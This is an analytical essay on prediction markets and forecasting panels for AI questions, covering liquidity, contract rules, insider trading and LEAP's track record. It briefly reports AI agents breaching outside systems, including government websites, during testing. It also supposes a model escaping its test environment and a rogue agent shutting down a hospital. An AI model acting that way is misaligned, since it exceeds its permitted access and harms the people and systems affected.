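| Leaderboard | Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | June 2026 | $1.82 million of volume |
| Product | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by 15 June | June 2026 | $225,000 of volume |
| Corporate | Anthropic's value when it goes public | November 2026 | $319,000 of volume across eight outcomes, spread of 5.6¢ on the favourite |
| Timeline | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | June 2026 | $78,000 of volume, 504 traders, $9,139 of liquidity, spread of about 1¢ |
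| Policy | The United States enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | April 2026 | 21 recent traders, $13,500 of liquidity |

The most detailed incident question is the one on Manifold about $1 billion of losses, but people bet play money there, so its volume can't be compared with these.

Leaderboard questions attract by far the most trading. Dan Schwarz, in the Asterisk analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, counted $25 million of volume on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. Even a contract priced close to zero, on Alibaba having the best model at the end of June, had $634,000 of volume, eight times as much as the AGI contract. If that figure counts each share at its full $1 payout, as some Polymarket totals seem to, people buying Yes spent only a tiny part of it.

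This interest doesn't extend far into the future, and leaderboard questions seem to attract little money even five months ahead. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a page on a market-tracking site, listed $1,400 of volume for Google in the December contest, $194 for OpenAI and none for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google's price was 12 cents. In mid-October, traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month and OpenAI less than 1%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. The July price wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the two contracts cover different dates and Google may have improved its position in between, but $1,400 of trading is little reason to rely on it.

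Corporate questions attract decent volume but can still have wide spreads. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A Yes share in that range cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is the same bet as selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents, as shown in the table. Buying one Yes share in each of the eight outcomes would have cost about $1.14 for a guaranteed $1. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, which is the border between the favourite range and the next one up.

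Readers often see only a market's price. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that the figure matters because it reflects real money at risk, but didn't mention how much money or what would count as a burst.

Exchanges evidently expect more demand. In August, the payments publication PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com launched a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses (announced in Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*).

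### The AGI contract up close

Polymarket's AGI contract resolves to Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created an AGI. The main evidence is information from OpenAI, though a consensus of credible reporting also counts. The rule doesn't test what the system can do, so OpenAI could build an AGI and not call it one, or announce AGI for a system that most researchers think falls short. The price therefore combines a forecast about the technology with a forecast about what OpenAI will claim.

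The price hasn't moved much, from 16% on 27 April 2026 to between 12% and 13% in June. In April, the Kalshi contracts that Solflare carries were priced at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The 2027 price was only a point away from the other exchange's price for nearly the same event. Some traders probably compare the two, because anyone who sees a big gap can buy on one exchange and sell on the other. That trading keeps the prices close together but doesn't necessarily make them accurate.

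The contract is thinly traded. Its trade records list 11 trades over about six days in June, for a total of 329 shares. The people who accepted the offers paid or received less than $100 altogether.

Every trade involved one of two accounts. Throughout the six days, one offered Yes at 13 cents and the other offered No at 88 cents, which is the same as bidding 12 cents for Yes. This kept the spread at one cent, much narrower than on the Anthropic valuation contract, which had four times the volume. The spread could have been this narrow even if the price had been wrong, and it might have widened a lot if either account had left.

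Suppose half of the $9,139 of liquidity was in offers to sell Yes, spread evenly over the 20 cents above the best offer. A $1,000 purchase would then raise the best offer from 13 cents to about 17.4 cents, and the displayed probability from 12.5% to about 14.7%. If the offers were spread over 10 cents instead, the best offer would rise to about 15.2 cents.

The best-model contracts are much deeper. In April, the contracts on whether Baidu, Microsoft or ByteDance would have the best model at the end of June had $45,000 to $60,000 of liquidity each, according to Struct, although none of the three companies had more than a 0.2% chance. With $50,000 spread out in the same way, a $1,000 order would move the best offer by 0.8 cents, or 0.4 cents if the offers were bunched. The same order would therefore move the AGI contract about five times as far, and the difference would probably be larger if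 the comparison were with a favourite such as Anthropic.

The AGI contract also pays very little for research. Suppose someone studies OpenAI and concludes that the chance of an announcement is 5%. Buying No at 88 cents would earn them 7 cents a share on average. Spending $4,000 that way would earn about $320, if that many shares were for sale at that price. This might pay for a day of an expert's time, but not for a month of testing models. An expert who already held that opinion could make a little money.

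However, the AGI contract is a normal size for a useful market. Schwarz found that the median risk-monitoring market had $82,000 of volume, about the same as this one. The AGI contract looks small beside the best-model contract because that contract is unusually popular.

### What the leaderboard contracts measure

The best-model contracts are more liquid, but it is less clear what anyone learns from them. Under the rules reproduced in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company in first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. If two models are still tied after the other tiebreakers, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

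Schwarz objects that AI experts don't regard Arena as a credible measure because it relies on votes rather than scores from objective tasks. He also thinks Kalshi's weekly "Best AIs" markets cover too short a period to help anyone make a decision. Overall, he judges the AI markets on both exchanges too low in quality to help people choose models, firms choose suppliers or officials choose regulations. His company competes with these markets, but his criticisms are easy to check against the markets' rules.

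Kalshi has also offered a more objective contract on which company will lead the coding scores on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a set of tests whose questions change regularly to stop models from memorising the answers. In August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic had the top score, OpenAI had four of the top six places and Google's best model was sixteenth. On Polymarket in October, by contrast, Google was the favourite and traders gave OpenAI almost no chance. Google's newer models may explain some of the difference, but the two leaderboards also define "best" differently.

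In the LiveBench contract, Anthropic traded at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35% and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%. If the panel was right, selling Anthropic would earn about 25 cents a share on average in four months. That is a lot of profit to leave unclaimed, but the outcome won't be known until the end of the year. Nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

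The rules also left out some companies, including Abacus.AI, whose model ranked fifth in August. If an unlisted company wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. The panel gave this a 9.5% chance, so the nine fair prices should add up to about 90 cents, not a dollar. A reader who treated the nine prices as a complete forecast would overestimate each listed company's chances.

### Markets on risks in general

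Questions about harm can attract plenty of trading on Kalshi and Polymarket. Schwarz counted 2,821 markets on risks such as a military strike, a measles outbreak or a bank failure, with $3.8 billion of volume, about 150 times the volume he found in markets on which laboratories would have the top models. Geopolitics was the largest category, and 199 of the markets were about conflicts and settled daily or weekly, so they provide a running measure of how fast a conflict is escalating.

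These totals depend heavily on a few famous events. The average risk-monitoring market had about $1.3 million of volume, sixteen times the median of $82,000. Schwarz also found that these markets follow risks that journalists already cover. He has seen news stories that cite a market price about a known conflict, but none in which a market price was the first sign of a risk. He thinks this is because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price.

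Questions without a dramatic news story attract less trading. Climate and natural disaster markets, like Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, attracted few traders, and organisations that respond to disasters didn't start using them. A rogue AI agent that shut down a hospital would be as newsworthy as a missile strike, and a market on what happens next might be very busy. But a market opened the week before, on whether this would happen, would probably attract few traders, as the climate markets did.

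### Incidents and legislation

There seem to be few real-money markets on AI accidents. In late April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed two contracts under Polymarket's AI tag, one on OpenAI announcing AGI and one on a moratorium on building AI data centres. Polymarket may have had a market on AI accidents under another tag, but if accidents were a major subject there, the list would probably have included one.

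In April, a contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027 had slightly more liquidity than the AGI contract, $13,500 against $11,500, but only 21 people had recently traded it. Traders put the chance at 27%. By autumn, they had more news to trade on. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on model safety with President Trump.

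The meaning of the legislation contract depends heavily on the wording of its title. A narrow bill requiring companies to report accidents and a broad one requiring licences might both count as an "AI safety bill", though they would affect risk very differently. An official accord that companies sign voluntarily probably wouldn't count. A policymaker who wants to know how safe AI development will be next year learns only part of the answer from the 27%.

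September also produced real AI incidents. Companies disclosed that their AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. This is close to what a forecaster would want a market to cover, and it shows what the rules would have to settle:

- whether an incident in a test counts, or only one involving a released product
- whether it counts on the day it happens or the day the company discloses it
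- who decides, if the only detailed account comes from the company itself

A contract that resolves on disclosure is the easiest to settle, but, as with the AGI contract, traders have to forecast a company's announcements. If companies became more secretive, the contract's price would fall even if AI had become no safer. A contract on damage, like Manifold's $1 billion question, partly avoids this because a billion dollars of losses is hard to conceal. But someone has to decide whether AI caused the losses, and that could take years of litigation.

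New legislation may rule out some of these questions. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber of Congress. It would stop platforms from offering contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death (Grigera Naón 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). If the bill becomes law, a market on whether terrorists will use AI in an attack would presumably be illegal. It is less clear whether the bill would ban a market on an accident that kills fifty people. A market on financial damage seems more likely to be allowed, though exchanges might avoid borderline contracts. The worst AI risks involve deaths and weapons, so the bill could restrict the questions that matter most for safety without affecting those about leaderboards.

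### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI companies know the answers to some market questions in advance. Early in 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't reveal the person's name or trades, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

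The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions held by 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again. The Information reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. They placed the bets within about a week before the release on 11 December.

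This evidence doesn't prove who was trading. Unusual Whales looked at factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some lucky beginners will fit the same pattern, especially if analysts look most closely at winning bets. Luck is a much less likely explanation for thirteen new accounts making the same successful bet in two days, although they could also have been acting on a rumour on social media.

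The best-documented case is alleged insider trading by Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between mid-October and early December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The allegations were unproven when prosecutors announced the charges in May 2026. Card Player had earlier reported that the account won 22 of 23 bets, all on markets about Google searches.

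In Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), Google said the information was marketing material that any employee could reach with an internal tool. A very large number of people could therefore have made the same trades. A market maker has far more reason to worry about a question with thousands of potential insiders than about one whose answer only three executives know.

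### Do insiders improve the prices?

Insiders clearly help in the narrow sense of making prices more accurate. If the 13 accounts belonged to insiders, their trades moved the price of a browser launch towards the truth. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, once called it "cool" that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market," according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

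But the improvement came in the last 40 hours, and two days' notice of a new browser is of little use to most people. The Google trades improved forecasts of what people had been searching for, which Google was going to publish anyway, and other traders lost about $1.2 million. An insider who knew that a dangerous model had escaped its test environment could reveal something much more valuable, but would find hardly any market to trade in.

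These cases fit the claim that uninformed traders pay for information. The suspected insiders could bet hundreds of thousands of dollars on product launches because other people were willing to take the other side. The AGI contract couldn't have absorbed bets that large, since its liquidity was about 3% of what the 13 accounts staked. If insiders choose markets where they can bet large sums, they will rarely trade in markets without uninformed traders. But the suspected insiders spent nothing to find their information, so the cases don't show that uninformed traders pay for research.

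*The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* argues that unchecked insiders could drive away ordinary traders and the firms that provide liquidity. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts this, but the evidence so far is weak. On Kalshi, market makers earned more per contract in markets about particular people and companies than in broad ones, so insiders hadn't made those markets unprofitable. The essay also notes that public blockchain records let copytraders follow a suspected insider. Copying could bring the insider's information into the price faster, but a trader who merely looks like an insider can mislead the copytraders.

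Insiders probably also matter more in some other markets than in AI markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) analysed all of Polymarket's settled markets and found signs of unequal information in some kinds of political market, especially those about military activity. These markets are also among the busiest on the exchange. Insiders may take money from ordinary traders without driving them away, perhaps because most never find out who they lost to.

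Another danger is that some insiders control the outcome. Kalshi announced new rules a week after news emerged that former congressman George Santos was under investigation for allegedly betting that he wouldn't attend the State of the Union address, after first saying that he would. An OpenAI executive could similarly bet on the timing of an AGI announcement and then influence it. Markets on accidents would be worse, because an employee who held Yes shares would profit from failing to prevent an accident, and one who held No shares would have a reason to cover it up.

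### How the rules have changed

Companies responded first, and in December 2025 more technology firms were making sure that their policies against trading stocks on confidential information also covered prediction markets. OpenAI already prohibited using confidential information on prediction markets when it dismissed the employee. The week the dismissal became public, Kalshi banned two people for insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

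In June 2026 Kalshi went further, according to *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet 2026). It now scores each new market for the risk of insider trading and manipulation. Customers must give their employment details before trading in high-scoring markets, and Kalshi bars anyone it identifies as a presumptive insider. Kalshi credits its screening tools with stopping at least 100 potential insider trades, and has made at least 20 referrals to law enforcement or securities regulators. It also promised to use the employment information only if it sees suspicious activity, which is hard to reconcile with screening people out before they trade.

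Under the rules, Kalshi would exclude a laboratory's own employees from a market on AI incidents, although they are likely to hear of an incident first. The exclusion should reassure everyone else, so market makers may offer more shares at better prices. The market would probably be more liquid, but its prices would reflect less information. Without insiders, it would depend on outsiders' research, which somebody has to pay for.

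The exclusion still seems right for incidents, because an employee might profit from an accident. A company or regulator that wants employees to report dangerous behaviour can pay them directly for reports. A report also includes details that a regulator can act on, whereas a price rise from 3% to 9% only shows that somebody is worried.

### Which questions attract money on their own

Uninformed traders bet on AI questions that involve famous companies, settle soon, and have a clear winner. A leaderboard contest ending this month has all three features, and a product launch comes close. The AGI contract involves a famous company, but only OpenAI can declare the winner. A question about whether AI will cause a billion dollars of damage by 2030 has none of these features.

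The questions that draw money overlap only slightly with the ones that matter for risk. A leaderboard shows who is ahead but not how capable the leading model is, since someone will be first even if progress stops. Release dates may help people plan safety tests by showing how much time is left before a model reaches the public. Neither helps much in estimating the chance of a serious accident.

Schwarz thinks better AI markets could still emerge, because there is demand for the present ones. The most promising are short questions about events already in the news, such as whether Congress will pass a particular safety bill by a certain date, or whether an AI company will disclose another breach of an outside system this quarter. They would settle soon enough to attract casual bettors, and their prices would be useful to a regulator. The trading record so far suggests that a market on a distant,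 unexciting question will get a few hundred traders at best, with a couple of accounts supplying most of the offers, unless somebody pays for more, as in the 2025 proposal to reward people for posting offers on AI markets.

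## Tournaments and expert panels on AI questions

Someone who wants a probability for an AI accident before 2031 can ask fifty people this week and get fifty answers even if they all agree, whereas traders who agree have no reason to trade. In a tournament or panel, the organiser supplies the money, so the no-trade theorem doesn't apply and nobody has to lose money for somebody else to win it.

### Paying for honest answers

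Suppose an organiser pays forecasters $100 × (1 − Brier score), with the score on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance faces these payments:

| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $30 |

Forecasters earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe, and they lose a lot of money if they report one far from it. But a small error, such as reporting 25% instead of 30%, costs them only 25 cents on average, which is little reason to spend an afternoon finding out which figure is right.

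Rare events make this worse. The same $5,000 of research, which will either raise the estimated chance of an AI incident from 5% to 8% or lower it to 2%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.0009. The organiser would have to multiply scores by about $5.6 million to cover the cost of the research. If the organiser paid only for improvements on the 5% estimate, a forecaster who correctly predicted an incident with certainty would collect $5 million. An LMSR that pays for the same research can lose about $1.5 million, because logarithmic scoring gives larger rewards for corrections near zero. A tournament also has to pay every forecaster separately. Scoring rules are good at getting honest answers from people who already have opinions, but paying for research on rare events with the Brier score costs even more than with an LMSR.

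### Turning many answers into one

A market combines people's opinions through trading, but the organiser of a poll has to choose a formula, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose ten people put the chance of an AI accident at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 90%. The average is 13.6%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers lowers the average to 5.5%, and the median is 5%.

Trimming the most extreme answers from a panel of ten protects the forecast from someone who misread the question, but it also discards the answer of someone who knows what the other nine don't. An employee who had seen an accident report could spend as much in a market as the order book would absorb, but in a poll they get only one vote out of ten, even without trimming.

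As Atanasov and colleagues did with the Good Judgment Project's poll, an organiser can also favour recent forecasts and good track records and *extremise* the average, which means pushing it away from 50%. A common formula for extremising is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is a number above 1. With a = 1.3, an average of 80% becomes 86%.

Extremising can help because each forecaster may hold different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three forecasters each have one independent clue that triples the odds. Each reports 75%, and so does the average. Someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds by 27 and report 96%. But if the three had all read the same news story, 75% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse. The organiser therefore has to guess how much the forecasters' information overlaps, or estimate a from past questions.

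For AI incidents, the formula can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an incident starts at 1% instead of 50%, and the same three clues point towards it. Each forecaster reports 2.9%. The right combined answer is 21%, but extremising with a = 1.3 turns 2.9% into about 1.1%, because it moves everything below 50% towards zero. Moving the average away from the starting estimate would fix this, if the forecasters could agree on that estimate.

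### Uninformed forecasters dilute the answer

Uninformed traders in a market lose money to informed ones, but uninformed people in a poll lose nothing and their opinions still go into the average. Suppose ten specialists put a risk at 2% and ninety other people put it at 20%. The plain average is 18.2%. In a market, the specialists could make money by selling at that price, which would lower it. In a poll, they can only submit 2%, and only the organiser can correct the average, by giving the other ninety less weight.

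Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasting programs show how much weaker forecasters can dilute a team's accuracy. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional human forecasters, a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The Good Judgment Project's small elite crowds beat its large ordinary ones for much the same reason.

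Uninformed forecasters do little harm if their errors are independent, since guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. But people who have read the same headlines about AI tend to be wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help.

So none of the three claims about uninformed traders applies to polls. People take part without them, polls don't need liquidity, and the forecast usually improves when uninformed participants leave. But the organiser needs a way to identify them, and there may be too few resolved questions about AI incidents to do that.

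### Contests reward exaggeration

Witkowski (2021) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers rarely pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score. They more often give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters, which removes the incentive to be honest.

Suppose fifty people enter a contest of 20 questions with a single prize for the best Brier score. Every event has a 70% chance of happening, the events are independent, and everybody knows this. If all fifty report 70%, they tie, and each has a 2% chance of winning a draw. If one entrant instead reports 75% on every question, they win outright if 15 or more of the events happen, which has a 42% chance. Once a few people report 75%, someone who reports 80% beats both them and the honest entrants if at least 16 events happen, which has a 24% chance. Reporting 80% worsens that entrant's expected score, but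 only first place wins a prize, so the expected score doesn't matter to them.

One remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with each entrant's chance of winning based on their score. In Witkowski's method with two entrants, each starts with a 50% chance, and the higher scorer's chance rises by half the difference between their scores. If one said 70%, the other said 40%, and the event happened, the first has a 63.5% chance of winning. Each entrant's chance rises linearly with their own score, so honest forecasting is again the best strategy. With many questions, the organiser holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. The lotteries add luck, so the best forecaster is likely to win only if there are many questions, and an organiser interested in AI milestones may not have enough.

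Contest scores can also mislead when people choose which questions to answer. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will have an excellent average Brier score but tell the organiser little, while someone who picks questions with roughly even odds will score about 0.25 however good their judgement. Organisers can correct for this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same questions, or by requiring everyone to answer nearly all of them. The Social Science Prediction Platform, for instance, asks panel members to complete at least 80% of its surveys (*About the Forecasting Panel*).

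Forecasts also go out of date. A market price can change overnight, though in a thinly traded AI market it may not. A poll keeps counting an old forecast until the forecaster updates it or the organiser drops it. It helps to give more weight to recent forecasts and to score people on every day the question is open, because a neglected forecast can then lower their score.

Polls still seem to have an advantage on distant questions. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which team polls beat order books when the outcome was months away, but only tied with them in the last few weeks. That fits the argument that traders won't lock up their money, since forecasters in a poll don't have to.

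### Metaculus

Metaculus is the largest site that collects forecasts on AI this way, and it doesn't pay most of its users. Its best-known AI questions draw well over a thousand people. About 1,700 contributed to the estimate that a "weakly general" AI will arrive in June 2028.

That headcount overstates how many opinions the estimate reflects. Metaculus has long computed its community forecast as a median that favours recent forecasts, weighting the nth oldest in proportion to e^√n. With 1,700 forecasts, the latest 55 or so carry half of the weight. This keeps the estimate current, but a few people who happen to update in the same week can move it.

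A forecaster's *peer score* on Metaculus is 100 times the difference between the log of the probability they gave to what happened and the average log of the probabilities everyone else gave it. Metaculus averages this score over the time the question is open. Suppose the others put the chance of an AI incident at 1% and one person says 2%. That person gains 69 points if the incident happens and loses one if it doesn't. If the true chance is 2%, they gain only about 0.4 points on average.

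The median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved from around 2040 in early 2022 to before 2030 by the end of that year. The forecasters may have been right to react so strongly to a year of impressive models, but anyone who had planned around 2040 had to cut a decade from their schedule within months.

Metaculus has a good general record, but its record on AI is thinner. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from it, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The other 42 had not, and a track record would be most useful for the questions that take longest to resolve. The study of a million resolved questions, which found Metaculus and three other platforms well calibrated overall,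 is somewhat reassuring because its forecasts looked ahead anywhere from hours to years, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

Accuracy hasn't brought in many users. Schwarz, Metaculus's former chief technology officer, writes in Asterisk that the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Schwarz did learn about COVID-19 from the site in February 2020 and cancelled a trip.

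Tournaments also need someone to pay the organiser. Metaculus sells tournaments, private versions of its site and the services of its professional forecasters, according to the site that hosts Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, so customers choose many of the questions. A foundation worried about AI accidents can buy questions about them, while on Polymarket it would depend on gamblers being interested. Questions without a sponsor depend on volunteers.

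### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change forecast catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward is unusual, since a market gives informed traders a reason to keep their reasoning secret. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions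 was associated with any particular view of the long-term risks.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and debate barely narrowed the gap. An eightfold difference would change most people's view of how much to spend on prevention. A simple average of the two medians would be 1.7%, which doesn't represent either group's view.

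The gap was hard to explain in 2022. The experts knew more about AI, but people who worry about a risk are more likely to become experts in it. The superforecasters had better records, but those records came from questions about elections and wars that resolved within a year or so. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research that found education and eminence to be surprisingly weak predictors of forecasting accuracy.

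By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki.

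Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. That somewhat favours the experts' general picture of AI, but it is weak evidence on extinction, because someone can be right that test scores will rise quickly and wrong about what follows from that. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the tournament recorded what well-informed people thought just before many of them changed their minds.

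### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

A single tournament can't follow such changes, so in June 2025 the institute started LEAP, which puts five or six new questions to the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which presents the first results, reports that 339 experts had answered at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

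Because everyone gets the same set of questions, nobody can pick the easy ones. People can still decline to join, and those who do join aren't typical. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the experts the institute set out to reach. People from the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of those who responded, compared with 18% of those it set out to reach. The institute reweights the answers to correct for this and says that doing so makes no meaningful difference to the results. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, but most surveys of AI experts do less to correct for who responds.

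LEAP pays people for taking part and, to some extent, for accuracy. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules and adjusted for question difficulty, and for the best written explanations. The institute acknowledges that large prizes for the top performers may encourage extreme forecasts. Since nobody can lose by answering a question, late joiners have no reason to skip any.

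Questions about distant or vague outcomes need another way to resolve. Where there is no reliable data, LEAP asks its own panel on the resolution date what the true answer was. This caused a mistake in the first report, on a question that asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The institute at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

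The share of a panel expected to say that rapid progress has happened is different from the probability that it happens. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to report it if it happens and 15% to report it if it doesn't, since people disagree about what they see. The correct forecast of the share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the probability. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that the report had confused the two, and the institute revised it. LEAP's AGI forecast should be read with the same caution, because it asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

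### What the panel has said recently

The panel's estimate of AI's importance has risen, but slowly. In the spring of 2026, its members again answered a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, and are now close to the experts. The two groups give similar dates for AGI, 2050 and 2047.

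LEAP also supplies forecasts for AI incidents that no market offers. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen if it does, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These estimates are rough, since the median expert on one question needn't be the median expert on the other, but a regulator could use them for planning.

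The panel's smallest probabilities deserve less trust. The median expert estimates a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and no record of accuracy will ever show whether 0.8% would have been a better estimate.

The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Conditional forecasts like these are useful for policy, but only one of each pair can be scored, because only one of the conditions can come true.

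### How the forecasts have held up

Some of LEAP's forecasts about what AI can do have already met reality:

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 87% by mid-2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
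| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% chance | Solution published in September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The 2025 result is from Epoch AI, and the 2026 result is from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the programming forecast, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched about four years early. The forecast of task length was nearly out of date before the survey closed on 11 May.

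The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, six of them unsolved when LEAP asked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). A forecast of 10% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81. Some of the panel's caution, however, came from forecasters who noted that at least two years must pass between publication and the prize, and thought this made an early date almost impossible.

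Every one of these forecasts was too low or looks likely to be. Early results overstate the panel's caution, though, because a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026 but can't turn out too high until 2030. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 is a fairer test because its date has passed. The result was well above the median expert's best guess, but still just inside the range that the median expert considered likely, which went up to 41.3%.

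Epoch AI had surveyed a different group about the same test, and its median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. Its respondents may have had better information, since they knew that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24%, while LEAP showed its panel a best score of 19%. If so, the background material an organiser provides can matter as much as whom it asks.

The public did worse than the experts, with median forecasts of 27% for the end of 2025 and 50% for 2030. LEAP publishes each group's median separately, so the forecasts of 1,400 members of the public don't dilute those of 339 experts.

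The resolution rules for other forecasts have also excluded closely related events. The panel gave even odds that a major government would restrict the first release of an AI system by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

On balance, this is good evidence that LEAP's experts underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of accidents, jobs or AGI, which also depend on how people use AI. If those forecasts are too cautious as well, 2050 is too late a date for AGI, but nobody can check this yet.

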